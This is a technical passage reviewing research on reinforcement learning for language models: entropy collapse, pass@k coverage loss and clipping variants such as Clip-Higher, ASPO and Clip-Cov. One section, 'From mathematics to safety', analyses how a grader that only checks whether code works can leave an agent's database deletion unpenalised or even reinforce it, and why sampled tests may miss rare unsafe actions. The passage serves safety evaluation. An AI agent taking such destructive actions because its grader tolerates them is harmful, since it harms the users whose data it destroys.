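| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 3 points while coverage fell by more than 4. Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once before reinforcement learning, and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On part of a programming benchmark, a different trained model solved one problem that its base model had not, but failed four that its base model had solved.

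One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem can guess the answer. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that were easy to guess, then read the reasoning for those that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The untrained model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is a poor explanation because code has to pass a set of tests.

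To test whether low entropy explained the loss, they then raised the trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the untrained model's. On one benchmark, this took a temperature of 0.9 and raised entropy from 0.22 to 0.47 nats. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the untrained model's. Matching the entropy did not recover the lost solutions, so the two models must have spread probability over different outputs.

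Wu and colleagues counted gains and losses problem by problem. They considered a problem part of a model's observed support if at least one sampled response passed the checker. For the models in the first six rows below, they sampled 4,096 or 8,192 responses to each mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 to each non-mathematics problem. They tested OLMo-2-1B only on mathematics, with 256 responses per problem.

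| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Losses exceed gains in every row, but some of the differences could be luck. A problem that a model solves about once in 8,000 attempts will move in and out of its observed support by chance, and if training had no effect, gains and losses would be about equally common. Chance could easily explain 16 gains and 23 losses, or 83 and 104, but it could not plausibly explain 48 and 175. All the models kept most of what they could solve before training, from 88% for OLMo to 99% for the two 14-billion-parameter models.

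### Why coverage can fall at all

These losses are puzzling, because in an idealised version of the training they can't happen. Wu and colleagues consider a single problem for which the model's initial distribution $q$ gives correct responses a total probability of $c$. If training found the exact optimum of expected reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the new distribution would be

$$\pi(y) = \frac{q(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{1 - c + c\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

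where the reward $R(y)$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. This multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, which is at least 1. Entropy may rise or fall, as in the earlier example with three actions, but the chance of success can't fall on any problem, and neither can pass@k.

So the measured losses come from something the idealisation leaves out. Real training estimates each update from a few sampled responses per problem and uses the same weights for every problem. It may also stop well short of the optimum or, as in many of these runs, omit the KL penalty.

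Reinforcement learning preserved coverage less well than supervised fine-tuning from the same starting model. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with each method. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions maintained or raised coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO, the reinforcement learning method, lowered it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher than fine-tuning with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%) but lower with 256 (55.2% to 66.9%). Before either kind of training, the model scored 63.2% with 256 attempts.

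### The evidence for new abilities

*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, is the best-known paper on the other side. It uses unusually long training with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference policy. According to the summary in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the trained model reached solutions that sampling from the base model did not, and it improved most on tasks where the base model initially struggled. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) specifies that these tasks were puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning problems.

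The two ProRL rows in the table may look like a refutation, but the benchmarks behind those counts don't include Reasoning Gym. Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on *ProRL*, tested those puzzles separately. The results depended heavily on the number of attempts:

| Puzzle | Attempts | Base model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 16 | 6% | 98% |
| | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
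| Graph colouring (20 vertices) | 16 | 4% | 100% |
| | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Moving boxes (boxnet) | 16 | 10% | 24% |
| | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Family relationships | 16 | 68% | 86% |
| | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

ProRL appears to have taught the model to solve dice problems when we compare the models at 16 attempts, where the base model solves almost none, but the base model solves all of them with 8,192 attempts. On boxnet, the trained model stays ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested, while on family relationships it falls behind. Some of the original gains may also have come from formatting, because the base model often wrote its answers in a form that the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues changed the prompts and the answer extraction to allow for this.

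*KARL* (2026), which trained an agent to search for information, reports that two attempts by the trained agent beat sixteen by the base model. It concludes that the agent learned something new, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that. In a smaller comparison, *What Broke & Why* (2026), the account of Verma's experiments, reports that Qwen3-14B gained 2.1 points on pass@1 but dropped from 66.7% to 63.3% on pass@64. On a 30-problem test, that drop would be one problem.

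Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) ask in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* whether agents differ from models that only write out reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool and allowed 64 attempts per question. On 100 questions that needed two unrelated searches, the trained agent solved five that it had not solved before training and failed one that it had. The counts were the same on 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first. On 100 mathematics problems, which were not part of its training, it gained three and lost three.

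Zhai and colleagues call this a genuine expansion of what the agent can do, but ten gains against two losses is weak evidence, and after 64 failed attempts the base model could still have a success rate of up to about 4.6% on each "new" question. Their formal definition is also hard to meet, because it requires a problem that the base model can't solve with unlimited attempts. Without truncation, a softmax gives every answer a nonzero probability, so the base model would eventually solve every problem whose answer it can write down.

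The strongest case for new abilities comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then used GRPO to train it to reduce a string to a single symbol. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took more than the 256 tokens allowed, so the model had to find valid shortcuts. Before GRPO, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After GRPO, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts, although neither level appeared in its GRPO training.

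Because the rules were known, Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every rewrite. The trained model had learned to merge several steps into one and reuse these shortcuts on new problems. They found a similar result with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports that a model's success rate on a family of programming puzzles rose from 0% with 128 attempts to 100% after training in stages.

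So training can make some responses thousands of times more likely, bringing them within practical reach, and can push others out of reach. Which effect is larger seems to depend on whether the training problems cover a skill that the base model lacks but can build from skills it already has. On standard mathematics benchmarks, the evidence favours a small net loss. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collected problems that base models failed in 1,024 attempts, and reinforcement learning made only a modest share of them solvable. Two models trained instead to imitate a stronger model's reasoning solved 59% and 66% of the problems their base versions had failed.

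### When the narrowing starts before reinforcement learning

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, and this supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can already reduce the variety of its outputs. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, varied the length of SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and saved it at five points between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs. Each saved model then received the same 400 steps of GRPO, in groups of 8 and without a KL penalty. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds and tested the models on 40 programming problems.

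| | 1.0 epochs | 5.8 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy before GRPO | 0.227 nats | 0.120 nats |
| Pass@1 before GRPO | 15.1% | 18.7% |
| Pass@64 before GRPO | 93.2% | 89.7% |
| Best pass@10 during GRPO | 80.6% | 48.1% |

The model that looked best before GRPO did worst during it. Aphale and Liu attribute this to groups in which every response gets the same reward, which contribute nothing to the update. With groups of 8, most groups are like this once the success rate drops below 8.3%. In one run, the 5.8-epoch model's success rate fell to 2.0% by step 200, which would leave about 85% of groups with no training signal.

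Aphale and Liu conclude that the overtrained model lost sampling probability, while the upper bound on what it could solve stayed much the same. The evidence for this is good before GRPO, where pass@64 differs by only 3.5 points across the five models. It is weak for the collapse during GRPO, because they report pass@64 only for the models before GRPO. Afterwards they rely on a "diversity ratio", the gap between pass@10 and pass@1 divided by pass@10, which stayed above 0.84. But that ratio is high whenever single attempts rarely succeed. If a model solved every problem 2% of the time, pass@10 would be 18% and the ratio 0.89. The 5.8-epoch model's pass@10 fell from 52.7% at step 50 to 17.6% at step 200, when the ratio was still 0.89.

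The size of the reversal is also uncertain. A separate evaluation after GRPO used 128 responses per problem instead of 20. In it, pass@10 was 59.7% for the 1.0-epoch model and 55.3% for the 5.8-epoch model, a gap of 4 points instead of 32.

Low entropy did not predict trouble across models. Under the same procedure, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's entropy fell from 0.399 to 0.185 nats, but it solved 35% to 41% of problems on a single attempt and all its versions ended with similar results. Raising entropy did not help either. Aphale and Liu retrained the 5.8-epoch model with label smoothing, which spreads some probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, and its pass@10 during GRPO peaked at 21.4%, the lowest peak in the study. They measured entropy only at the first token of the response, so their figures are not comparable with the policy entropies of Cui and colleagues or Jin and colleagues.

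### From mathematics to safety

Suppose 256 runs per task included a database deletion before training and none afterwards. By the measures in these studies, this would look the same as losing a solution to a mathematics problem. The deletion has left the observed support and its pass@256 has dropped to zero, but the entropy curve does not reveal the loss.

The two losses can involve quite different rewards. A correct solution earns a high reward every time the policy samples it, so if it disappears, it does so despite its reward. A deletion may disappear because the grader penalised it, or because training made other actions more likely without ever sampling the deletion. If the grader checks only whether the program works, it doesn't penalise the deletion, which may not become rarer at all.

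The idealised formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose training raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 99%. Every successful response then becomes 1.98 times as likely and every failed one 50 times less likely. A deletion that starts at one in 100,000 falls to one in 5 million if the grader counts it as a failure, and rises to about one in 50,000 if the grader counts it as a success. A million runs would produce 0.2 deletions on average in the first case and 20 in the second. A test of 8,192 runs would probably find none in either case. (Actual training can apply such a reward directly only to the deletions it samples.)

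The findings on mathematics do support the inference that an unsafe behaviour's absence after training is poor evidence that training penalised it. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found that models stop producing even responses that the grader would have rewarded, so an unsafe action could also disappear without being penalised. Absence before training doesn't rule out a behaviour later, either. Abdulsalam and colleagues found one that never appeared in 1,024 attempts before training but became common afterwards.

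The rates don't carry over to unsafe behaviour, though. ProRL's second version lost 7% of the problems its base model could solve, but that figure doesn't show what share of unsafe actions training removes. On mathematics benchmarks, a solution can also count as lost when it has only become rare. If a solution falls from one in 100 to one in 10,000, a user who samples 256 times will almost never see it, but an unsafe action at one in 10,000 would still occur about 100 times in a million runs. Direct evidence on unsafe behaviour has to come from sampling for it repeatedly, as researchers have done to find harmful outputs from safety-trained models.

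## Asymmetric clipping

Clipping contributes to entropy collapse, and developers can adjust the clipping limits by changing one or two numbers. A symmetric limit restricts probability increases much more for rare tokens than for common ones. In March 2025, *DAPO* proposed a remedy called Clip-Higher, which gives probabilities more room to rise than to fall.

### Why the usual limit favours common tokens

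With the usual clipping range of 0.2, a token in a successful response stops contributing to the update when it reaches 1.2 times its starting probability, so a token that starts at 0.01 gets only to 0.012. For a token that starts at 0.9, the cap would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the update can raise it to 0.999 without being clipped. The same is true of every token that starts above 0.83 (1/1.2).

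Below that level, rare tokens still reach the limit after a smaller rise in logit. A rise of 0.18 takes a token's probability from 0.01 to its limit of 0.012, whereas a token at 0.7 reaches its limit of 0.84 after a rise of 0.81.

*DAPO* reports that the tokens stopped by the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, which fits this argument. The average is low partly because the limit can't stop the most probable tokens, but the result still confirms that the limit was holding back improbable tokens in practice.

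Clip-Higher replaces the single limit $\varepsilon$ with a lower limit $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ and an upper limit $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. In the notation used earlier, the algorithm maximizes the average over prompts of

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

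where $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens. *DAPO* sets $\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ to 0.2 and $\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ to 0.28. A token can now rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 before it stops contributing.

This small increase in the limit compounds, because each batch of rollouts resets the limit relative to the token's new probability. Suppose a token rises exactly to its limit in every batch. Growing fifty-fold, from 0.01 to 0.5, then takes $\ln 50 / \ln 1.2 \approx 21.5$ batches at the old limit and $\ln 50 / \ln 1.28 \approx 15.8$ at the new one, or 22 and 16 in whole batches.

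Real training would be slower and less regular. A token with a probability of 0.01 appears in about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts, even if every rollout reaches the position where it could occur. DAPO's training set has 17,000 prompts and each batch uses 512, so each prompt appears about once every 33 batches. Training on similar prompts can help in between, because it updates the same weights. Updates to other tokens can also move a token's probability past its limit.

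The limits also apply to each token separately, so the probability of a whole branch can grow faster than that of any token in it. If a solution depends on five unlikely tokens and each rises to its limit, the solution becomes 2.5 times as likely in one batch under the old limit and 3.4 times as likely under the new one.

### What Clip-Higher did in DAPO

When the DAPO team trained Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. With Clip-Higher, entropy stayed higher and the responses were more varied. The team then added further changes one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem:

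| Training set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + Clip-Higher | 38% |
| + a gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token in a group | 42% |
| + replacing prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong | 50% |

Clip-Higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points. Two points is less than one problem on a 30-problem test, and *DAPO* doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, so this ablation is weak evidence that Clip-Higher improves accuracy. The changes are cumulative, so the gain from each may also depend on the order in which they were added. Replacing uninformative prompts helped most, but it might have helped less if entropy had already collapsed and left few prompts with mixed results.

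The evidence on entropy is clearer, although Clip-Higher wasn't the only influence on it. With the full recipe, entropy rose slowly during training, which the team found good for performance. Before they gave every token equal weight, training mostly failed to penalise long responses full of gibberish and repetition, and entropy rose too much.

The team deliberately left the lower limit at 0.2, arguing that loosening it would push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero and collapse the range of responses the policy samples. A token whose probability falls to the limit in every batch takes about 21 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.0001 with a lower limit of 0.2, but only about 14 with 0.28. At a probability of 0.0001, the token appears in fewer than one group in 600, so training has few chances to make it more likely again, even if it is useful in some other response.

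### Which tokens each limit affects

Whether a limit stops a token depends on the sign of the token's advantage as well as on its ratio. With DAPO's settings, there are six cases:

| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.28 | Ratio above 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Contributes | Contributes | Stopped by the upper limit |
| Negative advantage | Stopped by the lower limit | Contributes | Contributes |

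The upper limit applies only to sampled tokens with a positive advantage, and the lower limit only to sampled tokens with a negative advantage. If a token from a successful response has become less likely, perhaps because of updates to other tokens, the update still raises its probability at full strength. If a token from a failed response has become more likely, the update still lowers its probability.

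The objective adds up terms only for the tokens in the rollouts, so if no rollout deletes the database, the objective has no term for the deletion and neither clipping limit applies to it. A tighter lower limit therefore can't keep the deletion's probability from falling, and Clip-Higher gives it no more room to rise.

The deletion's probability can still change indirectly. Suppose it is one in 100,000 at a position where a safe action's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5 and the probabilities of all other actions shrink in proportion. The deletion's probability then falls to about one in 200,000. The fall is the same under either upper limit, but it happens about six batches sooner with the looser one.

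If a rollout deletes the database, the sign of its advantage determines which clipping limit applies. When the grader counts the run as a success, Clip-Higher lets the probability of the deletion rise further before clipping applies, just as it would for a rare but useful step in a proof.

### How clipping changes entropy

*DAPO*'s argument is about how fast useful rare tokens can rise in probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed that clipping can change entropy even when no token is more useful than any other.

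They isolated the effect of clipping by making the rewards random, so that a response's advantage has nothing to do with its content. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes on each token's probability then cancel on average. Once a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, clipping removes the upward pushes but keeps the downward ones, so training lowers the probability on average. This reduces entropy if the token is rare. Below the lower limit, clipping removes only the downward pushes, which raises entropy if the token is rare.

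Park and colleagues prove this for a tabular policy, to first order in the step size. For the natural policy gradient, the change in entropy in a given context is

$$\Delta H \approx c\,\Big[p_{\text{low}}\big(\mathbb{E}[-\ln\pi \mid \text{low}] - H\big) - p_{\text{high}}\big(\mathbb{E}[-\ln\pi \mid \text{high}] - H\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_{\text{low}}$ is the probability that a token drawn from the current policy has a ratio below the lower limit, and $p_{\text{high}}$ is the probability that its ratio is above the upper limit. The quantity $-\ln\pi$ is larger for rarer tokens, and its average over all tokens is the entropy $H$. Each bracket therefore compares the tokens beyond a limit with the average token. The constant $c$ is positive and grows with the step size and the size of the advantages.

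When the rewards carry information, the theorem weights the clipped tokens by their advantages and adds a term, $-\operatorname{Cov}(\ln\pi, A)$ times a constant. This term is the covariance formula from the earlier derivation, so the theorem splits the change in entropy into one part due to the rewards and two due to clipping.

The signs hold only if the tokens beyond each limit are rarer than average in this sense. For example, options with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.36 nats. If the rarest is above the upper limit, clipping lowers entropy by $0.01 \times (4.61 - 0.36)\,c$, or about $0.04c$. But if the most common option is above the limit because it has just climbed to 0.9 from below 0.75, clipping raises entropy by about $0.23c$.

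Park and colleagues rule out that second case by assuming a "heavy head", in which one token already has nearly all the probability. A token this probable can't pass the upper limit. For their proof, they also assume that the update before clipping used a single sampled token, the dominant one.

The assumption is demanding, since the proof for the ordinary policy gradient needs the dominant token to have a probability of at least about 98.7% when the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token exceeded 99% at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The proof therefore covers most positions, but not those where the policy has a real choice, which contribute most of the entropy. For those positions, the evidence is empirical. In the first version of the paper, Park and colleagues estimated the two brackets throughout random-reward training of a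 Qwen and a Llama model, and both were always positive on average.

### Training on coin flips

For the main test, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school word problems and rewarded each response by a coin flip. Entropy fell with both limits at 0.2, even though the rewards contained no information. Loosening the upper limit raised entropy, and loosening the lower limit reduced it. Entropy also fell in small Llama and OLMo models with symmetric limits, and in the Qwen model when the researchers changed the coin's odds or drew rewards from a bell curve.

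They repeated the experiment on a Qwen model with randomly initialised weights, whose next-token distribution is close to uniform. The standard limits almost never took effect on this model, so they tightened both to 0.02. Entropy still varied by less than 0.0001 nats over 30 passes through the data. This supports their claim that the effect depends on the lopsided distributions of trained models.

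Like the covariance formula, the theory is limited by its assumption of plain gradient steps. To test whether the conclusion holds with the AdamW optimiser, Park and colleagues copied a partly trained 3-billion-parameter model after one update and gave the copies the same second update with different limits switched on. The lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. Both effects were in the predicted directions in a real model with true rewards, and the upper limit's effect was more than twice as large.

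Clipping is still not the main cause of the collapse. When the researchers trained on true rewards with no upper limit and a lower limit of 0.2, entropy fell, even though the same limits made it rise with random rewards. Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell about 70% as far with one update per batch as with four. With one update, every ratio is 1, so clipping can't take effect. Some of the difference may come from the extra learning in repeated updates rather than from clipping.

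### Tightening the lower limit

If the lower limit raises entropy, developers can make it stricter, so that it stops downward pushes sooner, whether or not they also loosen the upper one. In the first version of their paper, Park and colleagues removed the upper limit and tried several lower limits on the word problems. A lower limit of 0.15 kept entropy from either collapsing or growing out of control. With both limits at 0.2, the chance of solving a problem within eight attempts fell during training. Controlling entropy through the limits preserved that chance, with about the same average accuracy.

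They later trained the same model with 15 combinations of limits. Runs with higher entropy had higher pass@32, but entropy had no clear relationship with average accuracy. Entropy exploded at a lower limit of 0.1, whatever the upper limit, but not at 0.15. Hao and colleagues also saw entropy climb steadily at 0.1 and drop towards zero at 0.2 or more, and accuracy suffered in both cases. The usable range is narrow, and where it lies probably depends on the model and the data.

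The best-replicated comparison removes each limit in turn. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO's dataset, three times per setting, and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Limits | Pass@32 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.2 | 53.5% ± 2.7 | 38.0% ± 1.0 |
| No upper limit | 58.5% ± 2.6 | 38.2% ± 3.1 |
| No lower limit | 50.2% ± 4.7 | 35.6% ± 1.8 |

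The ranges are standard deviations across the three runs. Removing the upper limit raised coverage (pass@32) by 5 points and left average accuracy almost unchanged. The gain in coverage is a little over twice its standard error, which is suggestive with so few runs. Both scores were lowest without a lower limit, which is consistent with the warning in DAPO, though the drop in coverage is well within the noise.

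A fixed pair of limits may not suit a whole run. In *What Broke & Why*, Clip-Higher delayed entropy collapse but did not prevent it. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) also reports a collapse with limits that treat all tokens alike. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes adjusting the upper limit between 0.2 and 0.32, raising it when entropy is below its starting level and lowering it when entropy is above.

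### How strongly training pushes the remaining tokens

Clip-Higher changes when a token stops contributing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit*, object that it leaves a problem with how much each token contributes before then. (They are not the group that studied forking tokens.) The gradient of a token's term in the objective, as long as no limit stops it, is

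$$\nabla_\theta\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\big) = \rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

so the probability ratio acts as a weight. All tokens in a successful response have the same advantage, but one that has already become more likely gets a weight above 1, and one that has become less likely gets a weight below 1. In their example, a token that has dropped from 0.9 to 0.1 gets a weight of only 1/9, although it has the most ground to recover. For tokens in failed responses the weighting makes sense, because those that have already fallen get the weakest downward push.

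Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 lets tokens whose probability has risen keep contributing until their weight reaches the new limit. It doesn't help the token whose probability has dropped, because the upper limit never applied to it.

The proposed remedy, Asymmetric Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (ASPO), replaces the weight of each positive-advantage token with its reciprocal. The token in the example would get a weight of 9 instead of 1/9, though ASPO caps extreme weights. ASPO keeps both clipping limits.

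The example is extreme. In the GRPO runs, the ratio averaged over a response was typically around 1.0004, so most weights were probably close to 1. Wang and colleagues argue that small differences add up over many tokens and updates, and they tested this on Qwen3-4B. When they set every weight to 1, entropy fell more slowly and final accuracy was about the same. When they instead gave every token in a successful response that response's average weight, entropy also fell more slowly and accuracy improved. The second test is better evidence that the differences between tokens matter, because it removes only those differences.

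ASPO itself slowed the fall in entropy further. But taking reciprocals also lowers the average weight of successful responses, and experiments by Jin and colleagues suggest that this alone would keep entropy higher. Some of ASPO's effect may therefore come from weaker positive updates rather than from a better distribution of weight among tokens.

Across four models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, ASPO scored 2.4 to 5.8 points higher than GRPO on the average of six mathematics benchmarks. On AIME 2024 and 2025, its pass@64 was higher in four of the eight comparisons and equal in the other four, so the gain in accuracy didn't reduce coverage there. It is less clear how much ASPO adds to Clip-Higher, because the first version of *ASPO*, by Wang and colleagues, labelled the baseline scores for the 1.5-billion-parameter model as DAPO's, and the later version labels the same scores as GRPO's.

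## Other ways to control entropy

Clip-Higher changes the point at which a token stops contributing to the update. Researchers have also added terms to the loss, exempted a few tokens from the usual update, and changed how the algorithm calculates advantages. Most of these methods keep entropy up. Their results on accuracy and coverage are weaker, and they differ in which improbable tokens they make more likely.

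### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

The oldest approach rewards randomness directly. If $L$ is the training loss, which the algorithm makes as small as possible, an entropy bonus subtracts a multiple of policy entropy from it:

$$L_{\text{ent}} = L - \alpha H(\pi_\theta)$$

At every position that a rollout reaches, the bonus lowers the logits of the likely tokens and raises the rest, including those of tokens that no rollout contained. In the earlier example with three options at probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, a bonus update of size 0.1 to a tabular policy would raise the second option's probability by about 3.7% of its current value and the third's by 2.3%. An option with a probability of one in 100,000 would gain 1.9%, almost entirely because the most likely option's logit falls.

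The bonus rewards spreading probability across tokens, whether or not they are useful. Most of a model's vocabulary makes no sense at any given position, so a strong bonus shifts probability onto nonsense. Cui and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on the coefficient $\alpha$. At 0.0001 and 0.001 the bonus had little effect on entropy, and at 0.01 entropy exploded. A value of 0.005 held entropy steady, but the model did no better than the baselines.

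Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, also tried 0.01, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps, and responses became much longer. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 47.8%, against 45.5% for plain GRPO. But pass@32 was lower than GRPO's on all four benchmarks where they measured it, including AIME 2024, where it was 50.1% against 59.8%. A large rise in entropy can therefore accompany a loss of coverage.

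The coefficient doesn't have to be fixed. Jin and colleagues adjusted theirs during training, with the aim of keeping entropy above its starting level.

The KL penalty also enters the loss as an extra term:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = L + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi_\theta) - \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)$$

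The second equation, written for a single position, shows that the penalty includes an entropy bonus and a term that favours tokens that are likely under the reference policy. Because of this second term, the penalty adds little nonsense to the output, but it also discourages useful changes to the policy. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, the penalty kept entropy stable but reduced accuracy.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

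Both of those terms act on every token in the rollouts. Cui and colleagues propose two methods that intervene on far fewer, based on their finding that entropy falls when log-probability and advantage go together. Each sampled token $y_i$ in a batch of $N$ tokens gets a score:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(y_i) = \Big(\ln\pi_\theta(y_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \ln\pi_\theta(y_j)\Big)\Big(A(y_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j A(y_j)\Big)$$

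The average score over the batch is the covariance. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, a small minority of tokens had very high scores:

| Tokens, ranked by score | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top 0.02% | 5.654 |
| Top 0.2% | 3.112 |
| Top 2% | 1.385 |
| Top 20% | 0.351 |
| All | 0.003 |

A token can score high because it is likely and its response did well, or because it is unlikely and its response did badly. Only unlikely tokens can explain the top of this table. A log-probability can't exceed zero, and the average log-probability of sampled tokens is roughly minus the entropy, so the first factor in a likely token's score is at most about equal to the entropy. The largest possible advantage in a group of 8 is 2.65, so even at an entropy of 1 nat a likely token could score no more than about 2.65. By contrast, at an entropy of 0.37 nats, a token with a probability of 0.001 scores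 about 6.5 if it appears in a failed response from a group where half the responses succeeded.

Clip-Cov randomly picks tokens with scores between 1 and 5 and removes them from the update. It removes 2 in every 10,000 sampled tokens, or about 400 from a batch of 2,048 responses of 1,000 tokens each. KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring tokens, the top 0.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter model. It keeps these tokens in the update but adds a KL penalty for moving away from the policy that sampled them. In both methods, much of the effect probably comes from weakening the updates that make rare tokens in failed responses less likely.

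These small interventions changed the entropy curve completely. When entropy under plain GRPO had levelled off, KL-Cov kept it more than ten times higher. Removing more tokens or strengthening the penalty raised it further. Cui and colleagues trained two models on DAPO's dataset, making eight updates per batch, and report these averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
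|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

(The plain averages of the seven scores differ slightly, and Clip-Cov is ahead of KL-Cov on the smaller model, at 41.7% to 41.1%.) The larger model gained most on the hardest problems. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 21.8% to 36.8% with KL-Cov, although Clip-Higher reached 35.6%. Clip-Higher helped early in training but then became unstable, and its scores levelled off and declined.

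Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), which compares six training objectives on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, reaches a similar conclusion. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy on the smaller model, and KL-Cov had the best on the larger. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early on, but the larger model still solved 71.0% of MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems. DAPO had the best MATH500 score for that model, 77.2%, but a lower pass@64 than KL-Cov (92.6% against 94.0%).

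One of the Clip-Cov runs also broke down. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Its responses ran up to the length limit, and the share with an answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every response fails, nearly every advantage is zero, so the run loses both its reward signal and the covariance scores that Clip-Cov acts on.

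### When entropy grows too much

Preventing collapse can cause the opposite failure, entropy explosion, in which the policy becomes so random that it stops learning effectively. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, using Qwen3-8B-Base trained with DAPO. Clip-Higher prevented collapse, but entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80, and after step 100 it stayed high and erratic while accuracy stalled.

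The extra randomness also became less varied. Early in training, the uncertain positions often held words such as "wait" and "perhaps". By step 80 they mostly held "so" and "let", which Wu and colleagues interpret as a shift towards fixed templates. Changing the upper clipping limit could raise accuracy but did not prevent the later stall. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 32.3% at a limit of 0.20, 40.6% at 0.26 and 39.7% at the usual 0.28.

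When they separated the responses by the sign of their advantage, those with negative advantages accounted for most of the growth in entropy. This agrees with the experiments in which training on only negative advantages left entropy high. Wu and colleagues blame the baseline, the group average that GRPO subtracts from each reward, and their method replaces it with a quantile. For right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of $p$ in the group, the new baseline is

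$$b_K = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p \le 1-K \\ 1 & \text{if } p > 1-K \end{cases}$$

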